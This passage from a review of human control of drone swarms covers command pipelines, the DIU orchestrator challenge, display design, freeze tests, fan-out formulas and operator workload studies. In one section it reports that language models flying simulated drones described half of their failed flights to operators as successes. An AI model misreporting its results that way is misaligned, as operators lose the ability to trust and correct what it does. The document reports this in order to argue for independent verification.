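2. **Plan.** The system turns the form into a sequence of actions. In Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, a language model writes this as a behaviour tree, a branching plan made up of conditions and actions from an approved list. If "stop" became "suspend", the plan is to pause, fly to a valley and search it. If it became "abort", the vehicles go home and the rest of the order makes no sense.
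3. **Constraint check.** Ordinary software, which the language model cannot overrule, rejects any plan that contains a forbidden action, leaves the permitted area or needs more battery than the vehicles have. Both valleys are inside the area, so the check can't discover which one the operator meant.
4. **Read-back.** The system describes the plan in words that expose its choices: "Red team, 20 vehicles, will pause, fly to the eastern valley and search it. The other 30 will continue." A read-back of "stopping and checking the valley" would be useless because it repeats the ambiguity.
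5. **Approval.** The operator accepts the plan or corrects it, for example by changing "eastern" to "western". If the system can't choose between the valleys, it should ask before it offers a plan at all.
6. **Execution.** The vehicles receive the approved plan, and their own control laws handle spacing and routes. Independent tracking then shows whether all 20 reached the right valley.

Designers disagree about whether a stop command should require confirmation. Ameri and colleagues require it for critical commands such as "abort", even when the model is confident, because an accidental command could end the mission. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, allow an emergency landing or return to base without a confirmation code, because a delay could be worse than a mistake. One compromise is to make the vehicles pause immediately and then ask the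 operator whether they should return to base. This works for aircraft that can hover, provided they aren't somewhere dangerous.

Who gives the approval also matters. For other dangerous commands, Ramos Silva and Burke's server sends its "are you sure?" message back to the language model, and no person sees it. This may catch some slips, but the operator has no chance to notice that the model has misunderstood.

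### How often language models get orders wrong

Error rates reported in 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Ameri and colleagues used synthetic speech in 11 accents to test whether their system understood each order. It identified both the action and the intended drones correctly 70.5% of the time with clean audio and 62.9% with background noise. The rate of critical commands carried out by mistake, such as an unintended landing, was 7.4% with clean audio and 15.3% with noise. Without the step that corrects misheard words, these rates were 32.0% and 41.4%.

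The researchers made the test hard by leaving the drone's name out of some orders and corrupting others, and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. A live operator might also have caught some of the mistakes during confirmation. But an error rate of 7.4% on critical commands is far too high for a system to rely on speech alone.

Majeed and Majid measured how often the model produced a plan that the software could run. After training on 2,063 synthetic examples, their best model produced one for 72% of 50 test orders, up from 0%. When the prompt included two worked examples, the figure was 98%. These figures don't measure how often the plan matched the order, because a valid plan to search the wrong valley would still count.

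Both teams used small models that can run on local hardware. Larger models would probably do better, but a swarm's operator can't always count on a connection to one in a data centre, so testers should measure the model that will be available in the field.

Other researchers measured mission success. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports that a swarm given a single instruction found the incident it was looking for in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) gave language models a harder task. They had to direct drones to find three numbers, add them up and send a drone down a corridor to the matching sign. Three models succeeded in 23% of attempts without a shared map and 57% with one. Each condition had only 30 attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that some failures come from losing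 track of the drones' positions rather than misunderstanding the order.

Ramos Silva and Burke had language models fly mostly single drones in more than 1,000 simulated flights. Perhaps the most worrying result is that the models reported 62 of the 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. In 23 of those 62 cases, the model had received a true message that it could easily misread, most often the word "success" when the drone had accepted a command but not yet moved. The models were also poor at timing. When ordered to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. A swarm's deadlines and compliance reports should therefore come from ordinary software and tracking data, with the language model at most putting them into words.

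Keeping a person involved improves a swarm's performance but increases the operator's workload. In simulated disaster rescues, *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) found that operator feedback raised mission success from 62% to 94%. The operators' workload score rose by about half, from 28.3 to 42.8, although the paper describes the burden as minimal. That increase might be manageable for an operator with one swarm but not with three.

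Language models need more repeated testing than buttons do. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that identical inputs may produce different swarm behaviours, so one correct response to an order is weak evidence that the next response will be correct. The 59 orders that must all succeed to show 95% reliability would have to include repeats of the same sentence as well as different wordings, voices and noise levels.

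### Matching the method to the order

An interface can offer several methods at once. Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025), in *SwarmChat*, combine text, voice and direct control with a module that suggests which to use. For the search swarm, a sensible division might look like this:

| Order | Method | What testers should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | A dedicated button that broadcasts to all vehicles | Time until every vehicle stops, including any missing from the screen |
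| Move 20 vehicles to another sector | Selection | Selected vehicles that stay behind, and unselected ones that follow them |
| Keep clear of a radio mast | Beacon | Vehicles captured by accident, and beacons left in place after their purpose has ended |
| Put more effort into one valley | Drawing | Vehicle-minutes in the valley and the longest time it is empty |
| Search until the wind rises, then return | Text or speech with read-back | Approved plans that differ from what the operator meant |

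The table omits leaders and parameter changes because the search doesn't obviously need them. Every extra method adds combinations to test. For example, a vehicle that the operator has selected and sent east may enter a beacon's radius on the way. The designers have to decide which order takes priority, and the operator has to know which one does.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

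The US military wants operators to give many more of their commands in plain language. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, launched a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The challenge offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a fleet of different vehicles (DIU, 2026). Companies could enter only before the first of several development sprints, and any that failed to complete a sprint would be eliminated.

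Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* describes the guidance to companies, which set a pace of about six months. One sample order was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It names individual vehicles and assigns a fixed formation, so a system could pass by steering a fleet centrally, even if it couldn't control a swarm in the narrower sense. Another order was for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crossed a certain line. To test that properly, evaluators would have to check that the vehicles respond when something crosses the line and stay put when something only comes close.

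The guidance also required the system to work with intermittent communications and to show operators realistically what they could still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". The second requirement is close to the ability to confirm compliance in the definition of positive active control, and it is probably harder to achieve than understanding speech.

A separate question is how much of the system should depend on a language model. According to people familiar with the plans, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted the same limit on generative AI in general. The limit makes the system easier to check, but translation errors can still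 cause harm. If the model translates "suspend" as "abort", the rest of the system may carry out the wrong order without any further error.

The challenge has not yet produced any public evidence about how well these systems work. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete. A list of winners would be of little use to a tester without the number of orders each system received, how many it misinterpreted, and how many of those mistakes the operator caught before the vehicles moved.

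## Choosing what the operator sees

After giving an order, the operator has to find out how the swarm responded. The screen can show every vehicle or a summary, such as the swarm's centre, spread, direction of travel, health or progress through the task.

Summarising a swarm takes much less data than showing every robot. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) compared the two kinds of display in simulation. Showing all 256 robots took 768 numbers per update, two coordinates and a heading for each robot, while one of the summaries took 34. A summary is also easier to take in at a glance, but the designers have to decide beforehand which facts about the swarm matter, and the operator never sees the rest.

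### A split that barely moves the average

Suppose the 50 search vehicles are working over a patch of ground 400 metres wide, and five of them drift 2 km east while the other 45 stay on station. The average position moves by

$$\frac{45 \times 0 + 5 \times 2{,}000}{50} = 200 \text{ metres}$$

A marker at the average would still be on the edge of the patch, and an operator could easily attribute the change to wind. The average is even less helpful early on. In the earlier example, the operator had 30 seconds to notice a problem and give an order. In that time, the five vehicles, at 10 metres per second, get 300 metres away, while the average moves only 30 metres.

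The example criteria allow at most five vehicles to fail to follow an order, and only if the screen identifies each of them. The same flight could therefore pass or fail depending on the display.

The spread of the vehicles' positions is more sensitive to a split than their average position is. If their east–west positions had a standard deviation of 100 metres before the split, it rises to about 610 metres afterwards. However, vehicles spaced evenly along a 2.1 km search line would give the same figure, so an operator who saw only that number couldn't tell a split from an orderly search.

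Walker's 34-number summary consisted of two ellipses and a cross. The outer ellipse enclosed the whole swarm, the inner one enclosed its middle half, and the cross marked the midpoint between the most extreme positions. After the split, the outer ellipse would be more than 2 km long, with the inner one at its western end, and the cross would have moved about 1 km. The operator would see immediately that something had happened, but the picture would look almost the same whether one vehicle had strayed or five.

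| Display | What the operator sees after the split | Is the split visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | A marker 200 metres east of its old place | Probably not |
| Average heading | Little change, since 45 vehicles carry on as before | No |
| Health | 50 working vehicles | No |
| Progress | A search running about 10% slower | A hint, and a late one |
| Spread | A standard deviation six times as large | Something has changed, but not what |
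| Two ellipses and a cross | A long outer ellipse with a small inner one at one end | Yes, but not how many vehicles left |
| Density cloud | A thick cloud, and a faint one 2 km east | Yes, unless the software hides thin clouds |
| List of groups | "45 on station, 5 at 2 km east" | Yes |
| Every vehicle | Five markers far from the rest | Yes, if they are in view and up to date |

The list of groups is probably the best option, since it takes only a few numbers and shows how many vehicles have left. It needs a rule for how far apart two groups must be to count as separate, and testers should try splits just above and just below that distance.

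All of these displays depend on the five vehicles still reporting their positions. If those five lose contact and the software averages only the vehicles that still report, the average position stays on station and nothing appears to be wrong.

### What people can read from a display

Showing an operator every vehicle doesn't guarantee that they will notice each one. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* reports that people can follow only about three to five moving objects individually and perceive larger collections as a single group. They estimate the centre of such a group accurately, but the centre hardly moves during the split.

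The same brief describes an experiment in which Tufts University and the US Army had 24 people track a group of triangles across a screen. The triangles either moved in lockstep or followed a leader, and their path was a straight line, an arc or a wave. The researchers recorded eye movements and clicks. The brief gives no effect sizes, but the design is worth copying because a display that works for a group moving in lockstep may not work for one that follows a leader.

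In the first of Walker's studies, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, flocking or spreading out, while some of the robots moved at random. On average, people could still name the behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving randomly. A lucky guess counted as a success, so the true figure is probably a little lower. People recognised gathering more easily than flocking or spreading out, by about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations respectively.

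Viewers did worst on the videos in which every robot moved at random. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the other videos included some easy ones. But the result suggests that people see order in a swarm even when there isn't any, which is a problem if the operator has to notice that the vehicles have stopped working together.

In the second study, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds and drew the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the real outline:

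$$A = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}$$

People scored 50.5% when they could see every robot and 51.2% with the two ellipses, which is not a significant difference. Two other displays showed only a few "leader" robots and scored 45.5% and 46.9%. The type of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores, while the swarm's behaviour accounted for about a third (both figures are calculated from Walker's test statistics). Part of that third comes from the scoring, since a small slip of the finger lowers the score less when the swarm covers a large area. Even so, predictions about flocks in the first 15 seconds overlapped with the actual outcome by only 25.4%, so operators may need help predicting where a moving swarm will go, whatever the display.

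In the third study, 21 people steered a flock of 256 robots past obstacles to a goal. At three random moments in each trial, the simulation paused and participants drew the swarm's outline and its heading. The ellipses again matched the full display for outlines, but the full display was better for headings. People were slowest when they could see only a few robots on the swarm's edge. The choice of display accounted for about 7% of the variation in time to the goal, 13% in outlines and 8% in headings.

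These results seem to favour the two ellipses, but they don't show whether an operator would understand that the swarm had split. Walker compared outlines that wrapped around the whole swarm like a rubber band. If five vehicles were 2 km from the rest, such an outline would include the empty ground in between. A participant could draw one long shape and score well without realising that there were two groups.

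### Limits, clouds and maps

Designers have tried different ways of combining the overview with the detail. TU Delft's *EID for UAV swarming* argues that current interfaces, which imitate cockpit instruments, force the operator to piece together raw flight data. Ecological interface design (EID) aims instead to show the limits on what the swarm can achieve. If 50 vehicles would have finished the search in exactly 40 minutes, 45 would need about 44, and an ecological display could show that the search would miss its deadline. The operator would know that the split mattered before knowing its cause. TU Delft presents the idea as a research question and reports no test results. The display would also miss any limit that the designers forgot. For example, if the five vehicles kept searching in the wrong place, a display that counted only square metres searched would show no delay.

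Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe a virtual reality system built for DARPA's swarm programme, OFFSET. The commander wears a headset and looks down on a "sand table", a three-dimensional model of the area that they can turn, enlarge and see through. A group of vehicles with the same task appears as a cloud, which can show where the vehicles are most tightly packed. Some details appear only when the commander moves closer, and a panel at the top of the view counts the vehicles by type and shows how many have tasks. One commander had up to 226 vehicles in the final exercise. (Whether a person can keep up with that many is the subject of *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023).)

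I3 groups vehicles by their shared task, so the five strays would keep their label and the panel would still count 50 busy vehicles. The split would have to be visible in the cloud. In the field exercises, the display also counted some vehicles as idle when they had failed without the commander knowing. As failures mounted late in a mission, commanders often went back to directing vehicles one at a time, so a swarm display also has to work well for individual vehicles.

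After the team improved the menus, the mission plans and the level of detail, commanders issued 147 group tasks per shift, up from 33 in an earlier exercise. This suggests they could act faster, but not necessarily that they understood the swarm better. The final exercise also lasted much longer, which gave the team more time to refine its procedures.

Another team in the same programme split the job between two people (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023, *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*). A rear operator used a map on a laptop or tablet, with a layer that coloured each area by how long ago a vehicle had last visited it. The second operator wore an augmented reality headset that overlaid markers on the real surroundings, showing where a robot was even when it was behind a building. The headset also showed a small virtual map attached to one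 of the operator's hands.

Williamson and colleagues tested two swarm interfaces in two field exercises. The headset wearer could check the map and the site against each other, and once compared a boundary on the map with the ditch it was supposed to follow. On another occasion, the wearer saw that the swarm had barely covered one building and sent idle robots there. However, positioning errors shifted the markers, bright sun made both interfaces hard to read, and careless hand movements could trigger commands. About 45 visitors tried the interfaces, and one commented, "I like the interface when it works." In normal runs a single researcher operated each interface, and there was no other display for comparison, so the exercises show that the designs can work in the field but not that they work better than a plain map.

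A camera view from inside the swarm is a poor substitute for any of these. Chen and colleagues point out that buildings and the camera's narrow field of view hide parts of the swarm, while a view from above shows its extent and connections. But the view from above needs either an extra aircraft, which can fail, or software that reconstructs the scene.

*A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management* (Hocraffer, 2017, *Applied Ergonomics*) covers 27 papers and concludes that adapting the interface to the user and the mission generally improves awareness of the situation, as does giving the swarm more autonomy. But letting operators choose among all these views makes approval harder. I3, for instance, lets the commander hide all the individual vehicles. If the system permits such a layout, testers should include it, because somebody will eventually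 use it during a split.

### Old positions and too many alerts

A marker on a map shows where a vehicle was when it last reported. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be 300 metres from its marker after 30 seconds without a report, and 2 km away after 200 seconds. The screen might therefore show all 50 vehicles on station when five have already reached their positions in the example.

In Williamson and colleagues' first exercise, information arrived late and the network sometimes took robots offline without warning. I3 put a yellow marker beside a vehicle that was out of contact. A circle that grew with the age of the report would be more useful, since it would also show how wrong the position might be. Summaries need a similar warning, such as "average of 45 vehicles, 5 not reporting". If the software estimates where a silent vehicle has gone, the estimate should look different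 from a real report. Testers can check these displays by delaying the reports from a few vehicles and asking the operator which positions are out of date.

Too many warnings can also be a problem. If each of 50 vehicles raises one false alert every ten minutes, the operator gets five a minute, or 200 in a 40-minute search. A single alert about a real split would be about half a percent of the total. Walker notes that people working with automation sometimes turn its alarms off, which would be understandable at this rate.

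One merged alert that five vehicles have left the sector is better than five separate alerts, but a second group that leaves a minute later needs its own alert. Testers should therefore have two groups leave the sector close together, and count false alerts as well as missed ones.

### Trust and explanations

Puscas (2022) warns in the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that operators can trust an autonomous system too much or too little, and that machine learning makes both more likely. In the split, an operator who trusts the swarm too much might see the marker shift by 200 metres and assume that the swarm had a good reason, while one who trusts it too little might call back all 50 vehicles because of five.

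Showing operators more information does not always help them. In Walker's fourth study, 22 people used 32 simulated robots to search for targets. Some of them also saw the radio links between robots and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds. Those who did found no significant increase in targets, but they reported a higher workload and, in questionnaires after each trial, less trust. The extra information accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in workload and 15% of the variation in trust. Many participants found it unnecessary or distracting, perhaps because the graph was away from the robots. Walker concluded that extra detail should be displayed on top of the swarm.

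Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the swarm may not have been reliable enough to justify more. But the participants' trust didn't follow its reliability closely. In some trials Walker unpredictably weakened the rule that aligned the robots with their neighbours, and the participants' trust ratings did not change significantly. The number of targets they found didn't change significantly either, so the faults may have been too mild to matter. People did trust the swarm less when its robots pointed in many different directions. That is an unreliable sign of a fault, because a healthy swarm can look like that in the middle of a turn, and five vehicles flying steadily the wrong way look orderly.

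Another remedy is for the system to explain its behaviour. This is harder for a swarm than for one vehicle, because no single vehicle's decisions explain what the group does. Suppose vehicle 17's position sensor fails, it flies east, and four neighbours follow. The software has to reconstruct that chain from the vehicles' records. Reporting that five vehicles moved east to widen the search would sound more sensible but be wrong. Language models make such explanations easy to produce, and the models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested reported half of their failed flights as successes.

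Puscas thinks dashboards that show part of an AI system's process can help with trust, but warns that they also add complexity and can compromise human control. Walker describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot explained its decisions. The explanations increased people's trust when the robot was reliable, but did not improve performance.

More recent research can help testers decide what to look for. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots about the difficulties of intervening in highly automated flight, using a method adapted to the study of trust. *Mastering a robot workforce* (2025) reviewed 44 studies of one person supervising several robots and drew from them a checklist for designing and evaluating such systems. Interviews and checklists can suggest what a display should contain, but they can't establish whether its explanations mislead people.

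Testers can check whether operators can tell true explanations from false ones by giving them a mixture of both. An operator who accepts 19 of 20 true explanations and 17 of 20 false ones finds them persuasive but can hardly tell them apart. Operators should do better if each explanation includes something they can check, such as "vehicle 17's reported position disagrees with its neighbours' measurements".

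### The freeze test

The example criteria already call for asking the operator at random moments how many groups there are and where they are. In a full freeze test, testers stop a simulated mission and blank the screen so that the operator can't read off the answers. They also ask why the swarm is behaving as it is and what it will do next. Human-factors researchers have used this method for decades, and Walker's pauses were a simple version of it.

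After the split, the operator should be able to say that 45 vehicles are on station and a group of five is about 2 km east. To score the answer to "why", testers need to know the true cause, so they have to create the split themselves, for example by feeding vehicle 17 false positions or leaving a forgotten beacon in its path. To score "what next", they can run the simulation for another 60 seconds after the operator answers. If the five vehicles keep flying east at 10 metres per second, they will be 2.6 km away, and an operator who predicted that they would come back will be wrong.

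The three answers need separate scores. An operator might nearly always spot the split but identify its cause only half the time. The operator could then choose the wrong remedy, since ordering vehicle 17 back to its sector won't help if it already reports being there.

The missions should also include swarms that have not split, swarms that the operator split on purpose, and swarms whose vehicles are moving at random. Otherwise operators will soon learn to answer "two groups, because of a fault". The calculation that gave 59 orders for a 95% target gives 29 freezes without a wrong answer for a 90% target. These freezes should be spread across several operators.

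Real aircraft can't freeze in mid-air, so a second operator with a working display can take over while the first operator's screen goes blank for a few seconds and the tester asks a single question.

Scoring well at a freeze doesn't guarantee that an operator controls the swarm well. In Walker's steering study, the accuracy of people's outlines and headings explained only about 5% of the variation in how quickly they reached the goal. An operator who first notices the five vehicles when they are 2 km away could describe them perfectly at the next freeze, but would still be almost three minutes too late. Operators who expect a freeze may also study the screen more carefully than usual. Testers should therefore run some missions without freezes and record how long the operator takes to mention a split unprompted.

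## Measuring how many vehicles one operator can supervise

An operator who can explain what 50 vehicles are doing might fall behind with 80, or with the same 50 when the radio keeps failing. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can manage at an acceptable level of performance. A simple formula can estimate fan-out, but it suits separate robots better than swarms, so testers also have to measure how hard the operator is working.

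### The fan-out formula

The usual estimate is

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure how autonomous a robot is.

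Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 10 seconds to give each instruction. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to instruct six others, so the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

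$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each drone waits 10 seconds before every interaction, the estimate falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4. A drone might wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people supervised four simulated aircraft, and including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from people losing track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that should have kept queues short, the predicted capacity fell by 36%.

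The first formula is too generous, because seven drones would need 70 seconds of instructions in every 70 seconds, which leaves the operator no time to look at the map. The second may look too harsh, because it counts a second of waiting the same as a second of work, although the operator can spend that second on another drone. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four drones would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would do so 71% of the time, so a 70% limit gives about four drones, as the second formula does. Cummings and Mitchell treat even their lower figure as an upper limit and not as a prediction.

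In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and also found that both overestimate how many robots one operator can supervise. They argue that neglect time mixes how long the robot can manage by itself with how long the operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example doesn't trust the drones and checks each one after 30 seconds, the fan-out is 4 instead of 7. An operator who trusts them for 90 seconds could supervise ten, but each drone would perform poorly for 30 seconds of every cycle.

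Interaction time is also hard to measure with a stopwatch, because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured how many robots people could run and calculated interaction time from the equation. If an operator can manage only four of the 60-second drones, the first formula gives an interaction time of 60/(4 − 1) = 20 seconds. If pressing the buttons takes 10 seconds, the operator spends the other 10 looking, deciding, or not yet noticing that a drone needs attention.

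### Why a swarm doesn't fit the formula

The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, so each needs its own share of the operator's time. This assumption does not hold for a swarm, which may need less of the operator's time because one order can move 50 vehicles, or more because one fault can spread to 20.

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe Northrop Grumman's swarm system and explain three ways in which an operator's effort can grow with the number of vehicles:

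- It stays constant if one command covers the whole group, as when the operator shades a valley on a map.
- It grows in proportion to the group if each vehicle needs its own command. Twice as many vehicles take twice as much work.
- It grows faster than the group if the operator has to coordinate the vehicles with one another. Their example is two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator keeps switching between them to hold the box straight. Ten vehicles make 45 pairs, and 50 make 1,225.

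Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research that found one person could command about eight to twelve robots. Northrop Grumman's engineers therefore designed their system so that the operator would direct the swarm as a unit.

But the way operator effort grows with the number of vehicles can change during a mission. The operator of the 50-vehicle search might send out the whole swarm with one order. If five vehicles then stray and ignore group commands, each needs its own order, and if their way back crosses the path of the other 45, every correction may require another. A test in which nothing goes wrong would measure only the effort that stays constant however many vehicles there are.

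It is probably better to apply Cummings and Mitchell's formula to groups than to vehicles. If an operator can supervise four groups, it may not matter much whether each contains five vehicles or fifteen. But every accidental split adds a group, so an operator who starts with three has room for only one more. Groups also don't fail independently, because a gust of wind or a lost radio relay can make several of them need attention in the same ten seconds, which is when the queues in the formula become longest.

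### Fewer commands may not mean less work

Two experiments have tested whether group commands reduce an operator's effort. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues had 16 people direct drones while doing another job. Each participant wore a headset and walked through a simulated city, collecting treasures and avoiding three pursuers. Three drones flew overhead and marked on a small map any people they found, but couldn't tell pursuers from harmless pedestrians. Participants sent orders through a touchscreen with textures they could feel, since the headset blocked their view of it.

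In the five conditions, the participant either had no drones, drew a path for each drone, shaded areas for all the drones to search, shared the choice of areas with the drones' software, or left everything to the software. Each participant tried every condition for five minutes in each of two cities, one more densely built than the other. They scored one point per treasure and three points for each of their five lives left at the end.

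People gave significantly fewer commands when they shared control than when they shaded areas alone or drew paths. The count for paths included three orders before the start, which the other methods didn't need. The eight participants with at least 1,000 hours of video game experience scored slightly better with shared control, though the differences between methods were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The other eight scored best when the drones were fully autonomous. The control method had no significant overall effect on their scores (p = 0.12), and the only two methods that differed significantly were full autonomy and drawing paths.

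The study had only eight people in each group, so it is weak evidence about which method is best. Three drones are also too few to show how the effort grows with the number of drones, since drawing three paths is quick but drawing 50 would take up most of a mission. The study is more useful as a model for setting up a test, because a real operator will usually have to talk on the radio or watch for danger while directing the swarm.

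Popović and colleagues left mental workload for later research. They asked participants how difficult each trial was, and participants rated only shared control as significantly easier than playing without drones. But this rating covered the whole game, including the chase, so it doesn't separately measure the effort of commanding the drones.

The other experiment comes from the University of Southampton. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) first showed 100 people with university degrees two 35-second videos of 50 drones. One video showed each drone as a dot, and the other showed a heat map of where the drones were densest. The heat map scored higher on usability (36.8 against 31.9), and 79 people preferred it for larger swarms, but 74 preferred the dots for spotting errors. Everyone watched the dots first,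 which may have made the heat map easier to understand. Nobody had to find an error or give an order, so these results are only opinions about the displays, which don't always match how well people perform.

In a follow-up, 15 computer scientists helped 15 simulated drones map a disaster area that moved. In one task, they clicked on places that needed exploring and the swarm decided which drones went. In the other, they chose each drone and its destination. The two methods produced almost equally accurate maps, and both did better than a swarm with no operator. Divband Soorati and colleagues conclude that choosing individual drones takes much more mental effort. This is plausible, but they measured the maps' error, not workload.

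They also argue that their design keeps the operator's effort constant regardless of swarm size, because the operator communicates only with drones in radio range, which relay the message to the rest. This may be true of giving orders, but the argument doesn't cover checking that they worked. In a separate simulation, a command took 100 to 200 steps of a 1,000-step run to significantly influence the entire swarm, and an operator would have to keep watching throughout.

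### Three ways to measure workload

Workload is the mental demand a task puts on the operator. Researchers measure it through the operator's own ratings, signals from the body, or performance on a second task.

The most common workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the operator scores mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and testers combine the six scores into a total. The separate scores matter as much as the total. When Chen and colleagues compared control by body movement with control by a conventional transmitter, they detected no difference in total workload, even though body control was more physically demanding. A buyer who read only the total might choose an interface that exhausts operators on a long mission. The index also relies on memory. An operator who struggled for three minutes and then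 had a quiet half hour may give the whole mission a moderate score.

Physiological signals include heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain. Testers can record them continuously without interrupting the operator. But these signals also change for reasons other than workload. A fast heartbeat might mean the operator is working hard, is nervous, or has just climbed the stairs.

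Testers can measure an operator's spare attention by adding a small second task to the mission, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If the usual response time rises from 0.8 seconds with 20 vehicles to 2.5 seconds with 50, the operator has less attention to spare with 50. Testers have to score both tasks, because responding to the tones also takes some attention and an operator might neglect the swarm to do it. A listening task may also not reveal visual overload, which is the more likely problem with a crowded map.

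### Workload when the swarm changes size

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles fixed, but a real swarm loses vehicles to faults and empty batteries and sometimes gains replacements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator's workload depends on how large the swarm was a moment before.

Thirty-four people recruited online each watched a series of seven-second clips in which drones in four colours flocked across a map using Reynolds's rules. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. The participant then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that stayed the same size or changed by two drones between clips. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by up to 16 between clips.

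People rated their workload the same or lower after a small increase in swarm size, and the same or higher after a small decrease, compared with when the swarm had been that size all along. For example, ten drones tended to feel like less work to someone who had just watched eight than to someone who had just watched twelve. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of these small changes. When the swarm changed by eight drones, the difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

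Hunt and colleagues think that effort lingers after a small decrease and that a large change "shocks" people into starting afresh. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved closer to it, so the reset explanation needs its own test. A simpler explanation for the results after small changes is that people tend to stay near the last number they gave. The study reports averages and standard errors but no significance tests. With four colours, a guess is right a quarter of the time.

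The task was also much narrower than supervising a swarm. Participants gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a missing drone automatically. The study therefore doesn't show how many drones a person can supervise, but it gives testers a reason to vary the order of their trials. If every operator starts with 10 vehicles and works up to 50, the ratings at 50 may be lower than those of an operator who starts there. Testers should also remove vehicles during a mission and check whether workload falls. It may rise, because the operator has to find out which vehicles have gone and which others will cover their sectors.

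### Two commanders and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme produced the best-known evidence that one person can supervise about 100 real vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, examines the operators in the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can.

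The swarm combined small ground robots with several types of drone, and most missions added simulated vehicles that looked much the same to the commander as the real ones. The vehicles had to gather information around a mock town, find a target and secure it. Two people took turns as commander, using a virtual reality display called I3. In a release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

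The researchers collected data during 12 shifts. Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these measurements to calculate a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

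Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 were in the overload range. That is 3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%. Adams told Mobility Engineering Tech that the commanders crossed the threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time.

The average does not show the worst periods. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander sent out as many vehicles as possible and tried to keep them busy. During the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the scores were in overload, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. Even a brief overload can matter, because in the example of the 50-vehicle search, a stray group reaches the aircraft approach path in two minutes.

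The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing at the time, and the commander was trying to get orders through to a restarted system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks at once, and the scores mostly stayed in the normal range. The number of vehicles therefore seems to matter less than whether the system works. Both commanders also found it hard to choose vehicles by hand when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. One had to pick simulated drones from real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

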